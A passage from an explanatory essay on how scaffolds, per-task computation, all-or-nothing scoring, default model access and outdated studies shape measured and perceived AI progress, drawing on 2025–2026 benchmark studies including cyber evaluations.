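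The team doesn't know why Opus 4.5 did so well in Claude Code. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. If tuning is the reason, part of the apparent scaffold gain came from training. The benchmark has only around 40 tasks, so each counts for more than two percentage points. Correcting grading errors and removing one impossible task later raised the score from 78% to 95% with the same model and scaffold.

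A scaffold like Claude Code wasn't enough by itself. METR tried it with an older model, Sonnet 3.7, in April 2025 and saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds. But better models can do very well with little help. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. Some of that score could come from memorisation, because the problems and their fixes had been public for years.

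Single model releases are harder to judge. CAIS found that Opus 4.6 scored about 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 in Terminus-2. But Opus 4.5 was about a point ahead in a February 2026 SWE-bench run, described by the programmer Simon Willison, that used the same prompt for every model.

Some apparent progress came from changes in how the tests were run, rather than from better models or cleverer scaffolds. When Scale Labs launched SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 23.3%. Scale's leaderboard later showed it at 41.8%, probably in large part because Scale allowed 250 turns per task, while some earlier runs were limited to 50. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Its default chart now leaves out the older results, which would otherwise make the upgrade look like an improvement in the models.

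Better models were necessary, but much of their ability reached users only through scaffolds that suited them. No one can say how much of the total gain came from each, because developers increasingly train the two together.

### Is a large stock of ability waiting for better scaffolds?

Some safety researchers think that current models can do far more than anyone has yet got them to do. Companies usually move on to the next model before thoroughly exploring the last one. They have also spent much more time on scaffolds for coding agents, because those agents earn a lot of money, than on scaffolds for running a shop or using a web browser. If agents make silly mistakes in those settings, the cause may be neglected scaffolds rather than a lack of ability.

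The scaffold comparisons give this view some support. With CORE-Agent, a serious research scaffold, Opus 4.5 showed little more than half of what it could do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a system that studies an agent's runs and then automatically rewrites the scaffold. It raised GPT-5.4's score on a command-line benchmark from 69.7% to 77.0%, even though the model already had extensive post-training.

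Sceptics reply that waiting for the next model has usually improved performance more than working on the scaffold. METR's 2024 tests fit this pattern, since OpenAI's post-training added about three times as many points as METR's own improvements. SWE-bench Pro scores fit it too. Opus 4.5 scored at most 55.4% in the scaffolds above, while Morph lists a self-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out ten months later. Anthropic's scaffold probably improved as well, and OpenAI has estimated that about 30% of the original benchmark's tasks are faulty, so a score near 90% is hard to interpret. Even so, a better scaffold alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points.

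Sceptics also point out that many failures look like shallow reasoning, which more tools won't fix. They add that the best scaffolds often contain a person's knowledge of the particular task, so some of the gain comes from that knowledge rather than from the model.

Researchers could test the disagreement by putting the best model from a year ago into today's best scaffold and comparing it with a current model on new tasks. If the old model performed almost as well, older scaffolds had been limiting it a great deal. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale. The evidence so far favours the sceptics on coding, where companies have already made most of the easy gains, but there is much less evidence about work that has received little attention.

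Even if the sceptics are right about the average, safety evaluators still have to allow for scaffolds that appear after a model's release.

### Disclosing the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a "Harness Card" listing the agent's tools, limits on steps and computation, rules for shortening the record, retry rules, logs, checks and permissions. To compare models, evaluators would either run all of them in one disclosed scaffold or test at least two models in at least two scaffolds. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues want benchmarks to specify which decisions the scaffold makes and which it leaves to the model. Starace recommends trying at least one alternative scaffold, an easy way to check whether a score depends heavily on the original one.

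The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team began with one standard scaffold per benchmark, assuming that models and scaffolds were only loosely linked. After the Opus 4.5 result, the team began to consider choosing scaffolds to suit particular models. But Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Evaluators could address both problems by publishing two scores, one from a common scaffold and one from the best scaffold they found, along with the time and money they spent looking for it.

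## Gains from more computation on each task

Epoch AI changed the scaffold and test environments when it raised its token limits for SWE-bench Verified, so it is unclear how much the extra tokens contributed to the higher scores. To isolate the effect of computation, researchers keep the model and scaffold fixed and vary only how much computation the model can use on each task.

A model working on the invoicing bug could use more tokens to reason longer, open more files and run more tests, revise a fix after submitting it, or make several separate attempts. Researchers call it serial scaling when a single run gets longer and parallel scaling when the tokens go to separate runs.

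The best option depends on the token budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares several of them on 15 hard programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens per task, separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks, longer reasoning 60%, and a loop in which the model revised its code after feedback 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop reached 93%, while separate attempts barely changed, at about 78%, and longer reasoning rose to 73%. Feedback can contain information that the model could not have worked out by thinking, but the model needs tokens left to act on it. With only 15 tasks, each one changes the score by almost seven percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

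### The curve of success against tokens

An inference-scaling curve shows how much success a set of runs has achieved by the time each run has used $t$ tokens:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t).$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $s_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ever solves its task and 0 if it doesn't, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first succeeded. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A curve defined this way cannot fall, even if a model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

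*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes joint work with the security company Irregular. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token limit raised scores by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but took 25 times as many extra tokens.

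In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this smooth rise by looking at individual tasks. A model tends to solve a given task within a fairly narrow range of token counts, so the curve for one task looks more like a step. The steps come at different token counts for different tasks, so the average over many tasks rises smoothly. Independent retries would spread successes over a wider range, because a model with the same small chance on every try may succeed very early or very late.

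If a model's score is still rising at the token limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. METR (2026) points out that if the score reliably levels off at a low token count, measuring it at one fixed token limit is enough for most purposes. But a plateau shows only that extra tokens stopped helping that model in that set-up, and the model may still be able to do the remaining tasks.

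*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) compares five settings for reasoning effort on circuit design tasks, using the same model and scaffold. Between the second hour and the sixth, the pass rate rose by 10 points at the highest setting but did not rise at the lowest. At the lowest setting, every run that was still unsuccessful after six hours had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour. After six hours, pass rates ranged from 8% to 82% depending on the setting. An evaluator who tried only the lowest setting would have seen a plateau and could easily have mistaken it for the model's limit.

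### The AI Security Institute's June 2026 study

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with unusually large token limits: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The main experiment used five benchmarks: TerminalBench (work on a command line), SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations, scored against doctors' criteria) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects). The paper also reused AISI's results from two cyber benchmarks, which covered ten models and brought the total number of models to twelve.

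Every model in the main experiment used the same simple ReAct loop. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older turns with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended early if another model flagged it for repeatedly submitting the same answer.

Each model ran each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. In the first, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and a fully correct answer ended the run. In the second, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The cyber tests also used five runs per task, but the model was always told whether it had succeeded.

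The researchers then compared scores at their own limits with scores at the limits that published tests typically use. Where the published limits varied, they used the highest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical token limit | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
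| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, calculated from the others, adjusts for how much each limit rose. It suggests that the gain on TerminalBench is small more because of the comparison than because of the benchmark. The token limit rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. The starting point of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit on any TerminalBench task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. This high starting point helps explain why the table seems to contradict AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, measured from 1 million tokens.

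Scores on SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench do look flat as computation increases, but at least 92% of the unsolved runs on each ended before using all their tokens because the model was repeating itself. The models had mostly run out of new approaches, or at least the rule against repetition stopped them before they found any.

The FrontierMath result is the least certain. It rests on 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems. The researchers also warn that newer models may have been trained on these public problems. The gains varied widely, by ±11.0 points around the average on FrontierMath and ±10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam.

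### Hacking tasks and the cost of long work

As the token limit increased, the cyber results kept improving for longer than most of the others. One of the two cyber benchmarks has 71 hacking exercises, each requiring the model to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. In AISI's earlier work with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

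The other benchmark, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a token limit below 30 million. AISI has since built harder simulations, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved the hardest one.

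Budgets of this size are not very expensive. At 50 million tokens, runs on AISI's tasks cost about $10 on average, and every run cost less than $60. Evaluations become expensive because evaluators repeat many tasks many times, which an attacker with one target doesn't have to do.

Longer tasks need more tokens because they involve more work. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. A task that took a person ten times as long required roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, even if the model could have finished them with a higher limit.

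Token limits affect estimates of time horizons. For the best models on AISI's hacking exercises, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The limit rose 20-fold but the horizon only sevenfold, so tokens were probably not the only constraint.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can get a higher score by solving new tasks, solving the same tasks with fewer tokens, or succeeding more often on tasks that earlier models solved only occasionally. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately as reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve a task within its reach. Reliability is the share of its runs on those tasks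 that succeed.

Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks analyzed. The fitted difference in reach between the oldest and newest models was 49 percentage points on the hacking exercises but only about 4 on SWE-bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. The analysis left out The Last Ones because it is a single task.

Efficiency improved on four benchmarks and showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The largest improvement was on the hacking exercises, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. This comparison could be misleading because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. On the 27 exercises that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

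A test with a low token limit can detect greater efficiency, because a more efficient model finishes more tasks before it runs out of tokens. The test may not detect greater reach at all if the newly solvable tasks are long. Suppose an old model can do hacking tasks that take a person up to two hours, and a new one can do tasks that take up to ten. If the token limit stops both models at tasks that take a person about two hours, their scores would be nearly the same.

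AISI's data fit this explanation. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons on the hacking exercises was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Someone who tested only with the smaller budget would have underestimated both the best model's ability and the speed of progress.

The understatement may not grow with every generation, though. Once they had begun to succeed, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but the other three benchmarks showed little such trend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Newer models also tended to start succeeding with fewer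 tokens, which helps them in tests with low limits. The warning applies most clearly to long tasks in which a model can make progress and correct its mistakes.

### Knowing which answer is right

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model couldn't identify which one. Their curves therefore measure whether a model can find a correct answer, but a user would not always receive that answer.

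On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first submissions were right about 24% of the time, both with and without feedback on their answers. By the end, about 50% of runs with feedback contained a right answer, compared with about 33% of runs without it. The models took about a dozen submissions to get most of this gain. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying every option, but being told "wrong" still lets a model rule out one answer after another. Few people with a difficult question can get this feedback, because it has to come from someone who already knows the answer.

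Feedback made less difference on the other benchmarks. It significantly raised the chance of eventual success on SWE-bench Pro, where repeated submission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, but it had no significant effect on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench. Larger budgets added 11.9 points on FrontierMath with feedback and 11.4 without, compared with 15.5 and 8.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

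To get closer to ordinary use, the researchers rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The researchers say rates didn't fall on SWE-bench Pro, because models kept a correct fix once they had found it. That can only be true of the last submission, since the first was right much less often. A programmer who waits for the model's final fix would therefore get most of the benefit, but a patient who takes a chatbot's final answer might get a worse one than it gave earlier.

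The gains followed broadly the same pattern under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so a product could include its own checker.

Parallel attempts also require someone to pick out the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues divided each benchmark's full token limit among ten runs instead of giving it all to one, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. The score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It rose by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, where each run needs many tokens to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

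The HealthBench figure probably overstates the improvement. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores often differed considerably from those of two stronger graders. When one good score in ten is enough, an answer that the grader overrates can count as a success. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors went both ways and so cancel out, but they would do so in an average, not in this measure.

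Hacking is different because attackers can often tell whether they have got in or found the file they wanted. Telling a model when it has succeeded in a cyber test is therefore fairly realistic help. The researchers make a similar point about code and formal proofs.

### Larger budgets since the study

Two later experiments raised time limits instead of token limits, and in both the gaps between scaffolds shrank. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired faulty tasks in TerminalBench and found that more than half of the failed runs on the new version had run out of time. They then gave selected agents up to 32 times as long. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and the extra time closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap fell from 30 points to 5. On the circuit-design benchmark, pass rates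 for one model in five scaffolds ranged from 56% to 72% after two hours and from 80% to 86% after six.

Some of the scaffold gains in published comparisons may therefore be gains in speed. A speed gain still matters to someone waiting for an answer, but it is weak evidence that the model has an ability that doesn't appear with the slower scaffold.

In the TerminalBench experiment, smaller models such as Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B solved many more tasks with longer time limits, but levelled off below the stronger models. For most models, few runs still ran out of time at the largest limit, so lack of time was no longer the main reason for their remaining failures.

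Heavy token use also does not indicate ability. On a different circuit benchmark, *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes an agent whose job was to train another model. The agent spent about 14 million extra tokens refining its original strategy when it needed a different one. The trained model got only one more correct answer on a mathematics competition as a result, and even that could have been chance.

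*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has the largest budgets. The model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. On the current leaderboard, each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens over seven days. In an earlier test without a time limit, one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks.

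The original programs are public, so the models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI can't rule out that memorisation had some effect, but thinks it was not the main cause of the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some they had memorised.

The models also had an unusually good way to check their work. As Epoch AI explains, they could run the original program without limit, compare its output with that of their own version, and score their code on a large set of tests before submitting it. About a third of the tests stayed hidden, so the models couldn't pass by copying the expected outputs. A company replacing an old program could give a model similar help, but someone who wants a new program usually has no working copy to compare it with and would have to write the tests first.

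## Why large gains can look small to users and readers

On a task like rebuilding a 16,000-line program, a better model makes an obvious difference. Most requests to a chatbot are far easier, and older models already answered many of them well. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compares two models' answers to someone in San Francisco who wants to cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. Both the older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol predict a dry ride with a headwind. The older model recommends a light windbreaker, and the newer one recommends a light wind layer. The new answer is shorter and comes with a weather display, but the cyclist would probably do the same thing after reading either.

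### Easy requests and unnoticed errors

Suppose 95% of a person's requests are easy and a model handles 97% of those well. The other 5% are hard, and it handles only 20% of them. Its overall success rate is about 93%. If a new model handles 80% of the hard requests, four times as many as before, the overall rate rises to only 96%. Someone who never asks anything hard sees no change. People may also stop bringing hard requests to a chatbot after a few failures, and then they won't find out when a new model can handle them.

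Everyday answers still had room to improve, though. OpenAI found that on financial, medical and legal questions requiring factual detail, GPT-5.6 Sol gave answers with at least one factual error 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI ran this test itself and doesn't give the original error rate. If it was 10%, a person who asked ten such questions a week would have gone from about one flawed answer a week to about one every three weeks. Many people would miss that improvement because they usually can't tell when a chatbot's answer about something like a tax rule is slightly wrong.

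### Small gains in reliability

On longer tasks, a tiny improvement per step can matter a great deal. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. It then completes $t$ steps without an error with probability $p^t$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and solving for $t$ gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

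$$H_s(p)=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task about 69 steps long. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the task can be about 693 steps long for the same chance of success.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
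| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

A user would notice the difference between these models on the first day of a 500-step job, but only after hundreds of one-step questions.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the formula to explain how progress can look slow on one chart and fast on another. For the 50% task length to double six times, from 1 step to 64, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points, and the last requires about one. A benchmark of short questions would therefore show shrinking gains while the length of task the model could finish kept growing exponentially.

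To test long tasks directly, Sinha and colleagues gave models a job that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but larger models generally lasted longer than smaller ones. Even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the chance that the total was still correct fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without written reasoning.

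If Qwen3-32B had stayed 99% accurate, it would have lasted about 69 turns, so the assumption of constant, independent errors fails here. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attributed to the record's length. Inserting wrong totals lowered accuracy further, and the more they inserted, the more it fell. Very large models coped well with a long, correct record but still made more mistakes after seeing mistakes. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not become less accurate after seeing mistakes, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

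The other assumption, that a model never corrects an error, can lead us to underestimate how many steps it can manage. If the model corrects a share $c$ of its errors, the chance of a lasting error at each step is $(1-p)(1-c)$. With $p=99\%$ and $c=90\%$, that is 0.1%, so the model can again manage 693 steps, although its accuracy on a single step hasn't changed. But a model can also make mistakes when checking its work. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their totals, Gemma 3 models improved at first but ran out of room for text sooner, while the reasoning versions of Qwen3 barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

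The steps in real work also vary in difficulty. If a model does each of 99 steps in a 100-step job with 99.9% accuracy and the remaining one with 30%, it completes the job about 27% of the time. Making the 99 easy steps perfect would raise that only to 30%. So although the formula explains why small gains can matter so much, it's a poor guide to how much longer a particular model's tasks will get.

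Leading models still differed widely. In another test, each model received all its words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the formula held exactly, accuracy per step would be 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude Sonnet 4, a difference too small to notice when asking for one sum at a time.

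### All-or-nothing scoring

These experiments count a run as successful only if every step is correct. Anyone who follows only a score of that kind will see little change for a long time as a model improves, and then a sudden jump. For example, if a job has ten independent parts, raising accuracy on each part from 50% to 70% raises the share of perfect jobs from 0.1% to 3%. At 90% accuracy the share is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%.

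Scores on short questions, by contrast, rise with the early gains and flatten when accuracy gets high, which is when long jobs start to succeed. An observer with only these two kinds of test could see short-question scores level off near the top while long-job scores stay near zero, even though the model is improving steadily.

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to judge usefulness. If an invoicing program converts dates in three places and a model fixes only two, some customers still get the wrong due date. In other cases, all-or-nothing scoring is too harsh. Claude Opus 4.7's rebuilt biology program passed all but one of 2,001 tests, but it would have scored zero if it had to pass them all. Partial credit shows gradual progress, but that progress may not lead to complete success. In the robot-puzzle experiments, training on partial credit alone stalled.

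### Free, default and older versions

Many people have never used the models they read about in the news. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026. Some of the others had paid access through an employer, but the great majority probably used the free version.

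Before August 2025, ChatGPT users generally had to pick a reasoning model from a menu to use one, and few did. Willison (2025) quotes figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Just before GPT-5 came out, eleven months after OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan used a reasoning model on a given day. GPT-5 came with a router that sent some questions to a reasoning model automatically, and the shares rose to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers.

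In the word-adding test, DeepSeek-V3 could complete no more than six steps in one reply when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, could complete more than 100. A person who judged AI by the direct answers would have missed most of this gain.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped using the router to switch free users to reasoning models and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Cost was probably not the only reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that the most powerful reasoning models can take several minutes to answer, and most users don't want to wait. The performance users see can therefore stay below what the available models offer, partly because people prefer a quick answer.

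By October 2026, the model people used in ChatGPT's chat window depended on their plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan got the smaller GPT-6 Luna, and other paying users got GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from the same month, still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna for the first two plans. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network attack, was available in ordinary chats only on business plans and on Pro plans starting at $100 a month. Plus subscribers could use it only in OpenAI's separate products for longer work and coding.

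Free users get better answers as default models improve, but their experience is a poor guide to the best model available at the time. When OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the free default in August 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* criticized OpenAI for ending free users' access to its best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the previous free model, with 62% fewer answers containing errors in its test of factual questions.

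### Old models in published studies

Published studies have a similar problem to personal impressions. For *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of academic work for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that had tested a named model on an applied task, most often in medicine. They used a language model to sort the papers and compared a sample of its decisions with those of human coders.

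The study compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among the 12,668 papers that could be placed on that scale, the median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap also grew by about 4.07 points with each year of publication.

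The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay between testing and publication raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay cuts it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that gave a test date and could be placed on the scale, the median gap was only 3.52.

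The last two figures are close, which might mean that papers typically appear closer to a year than to six months after the test, or that researchers who record their test dates tend to use newer models. Medical papers gave a date far more often than programming papers, so the dated papers aren't a random sample. Either way, 10.45 is better understood as the result of one assumption about dates than as a measured distance.

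A reader faces a larger gap than the researcher did, because models keep improving while a paper waits to come out. The average model in newly published papers was 7.64 points behind the best one available in April 2023 and 22.46 points behind in April 2026. Some papers from 2025 and 2026 still had GPT-3.5 or something older as their strongest model, though most of these said only "ChatGPT", which the study counted as GPT-3.5. Counting such unclear names differently lowers the overall median gap to 9.01 points.

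Abstracts often leave out the details readers need to correct for this. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general rather than about the models tested, and this practice is becoming more common. Among papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether reasoning was on. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at a diagnosis may not know that the test used a small model with reasoning turned off.

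After allowing for field and year, the study found that papers with negative conclusions were no further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, so it does not support dismissing pessimistic papers as wrong because they tested old models. The researchers did not repeat any experiment with a newer model, and they warn that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A current model might fail the same test. A study of a cheap default model can also be the right source on what patients get when they ask a free chatbot, since that is close to realised performance. It misleads when people take it as an estimate of the capability stock.

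### o3 and the talk of a slowdown

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that simply making models larger no longer brought proportional gains. News reports described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, and many articles said that AI had hit a wall. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with much higher scores on several difficult benchmarks. The journalist Garrison Lovely notes in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a post in the newsletter Obsolete, that most big news sites did not mention the announcement. The next day, headlines in four major publications still suggested that progress was slowing.

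Lovely, too, had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, but he had changed his mind by January 2025. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) argues that progress had moved to places where most people would not see it. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard science questions, and by September 2024 o1 had passed human experts. The top score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Few people do graduate-level science or maintain large programs, and ordinary users kept meeting chatbots that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry".

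Lovely's evidence was mostly benchmark scores, which might not carry over to real work, and o3's scores came from a model the public could not yet use. He also cites a METR comparison on unfamiliar machine-learning tasks, which is somewhat closer to real work. AI agents beat human experts when both had two hours. The median expert won with more time, but at eight hours the best agents still beat more than a third of the experts.

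Sutskever's remark and Lovely's argument are compatible. Larger pre-training runs could be bringing smaller gains while reinforcement learning for reasoning brought bigger ones. Most users didn't see the gains from reinforcement learning because they didn't use reasoning models.

### GPT-5 and the charge of narrow gains

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 after weeks of publicity, and many people were disappointed. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes it as "just fine", better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. More than 4,000 users, a tiny share of ChatGPT's total, signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) attributes some of the anger to people's attachment to the old models, and people can prefer a model's manner even when a newer model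 is more capable.

Newport went further than the reviews and argued that large leaps in practical usefulness had stopped. In his account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved at almost everything because OpenAI had scaled up pre-training. When scaling became less effective, companies turned to post-training, which raised scores on particular benchmarks but produced gains that were "much more focused than before". He expected products to improve in small steps from then on.

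How much better GPT-5 seemed depended on which model people compared it with. The few who already used o3 had seen much of the improvement months earlier. Most free users had not, so GPT-5 could have been a big jump for them, but even with the router only 7% used a reasoning model on a given day. In tests that Sinha and colleagues published a month later, GPT-5 completed five times as many steps as the next best model, a difference hardly anyone would discover by chatting.

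Better access did not always help, though. One commenter on Newport's post, who had a doctorate in an obscure field, had an employer that provided only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Another commenter predicted that GPT-5's reasoning mode would be a huge improvement. The first commenter tried it on a puzzle from work and got a confident wrong answer with invented references. This is only one anecdote, but in this case the older models were not the whole problem.

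### What the later evidence supports

Newport's forecast has held up poorly. Within a few months Claude Opus 4.5 was reproducing most of the scientific results in CORE-Bench, and by mid-2026 millions of people were using coding agents every week. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. These are substantial advances, and the coding agents brought practical gains as well as higher scores. Lovely saw o3 as a sign that large improvements were under way while the public saw little, and that view fits these events much better than Newport's.

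Newport's description of where the gains would occur has proved more accurate than his forecast. The clearest advances have come in mathematics, programming and hacking, where a computer can check the result and reinforcement learning works well. Medical conversations were also the only benchmark on which the AI Security Institute found no gain in reliability. But the drop in factual errors on financial, medical and legal questions suggests that the gains weren't confined to tasks a computer can check.

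It is harder to say how much of the time users saw little improvement because the gains were hidden from them, and how much because there were no gains. A fair test would give people old and new models, unlabeled and at their best settings, to try on tasks from their own lives that models had failed before. Someone competent would also need to check the answers, since users often can't.

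## Unused ability or missing ability in the workplace

At work, someone usually checks a model's answers because a colleague or customer has to rely on them. Employers should therefore notice a large gain in ability sooner than people who chat with the model at home. Yet *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) observes that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it beats people.

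One explanation is unused ability. Organisations could already get far more from current systems, but haven't changed how they work. Another is missing ability: benchmarks overstate how much useful work the systems can do, so there is less to use than the scores suggest. People often argue for one against the other, although both can be true. Let $B$ be a model's benchmark score, and let $S$ and $R$ be its capability stock and realised performance on a firm's own tasks, judged by the firm's own standard. Then

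$$B-R=(B-S)+(S-R),$$

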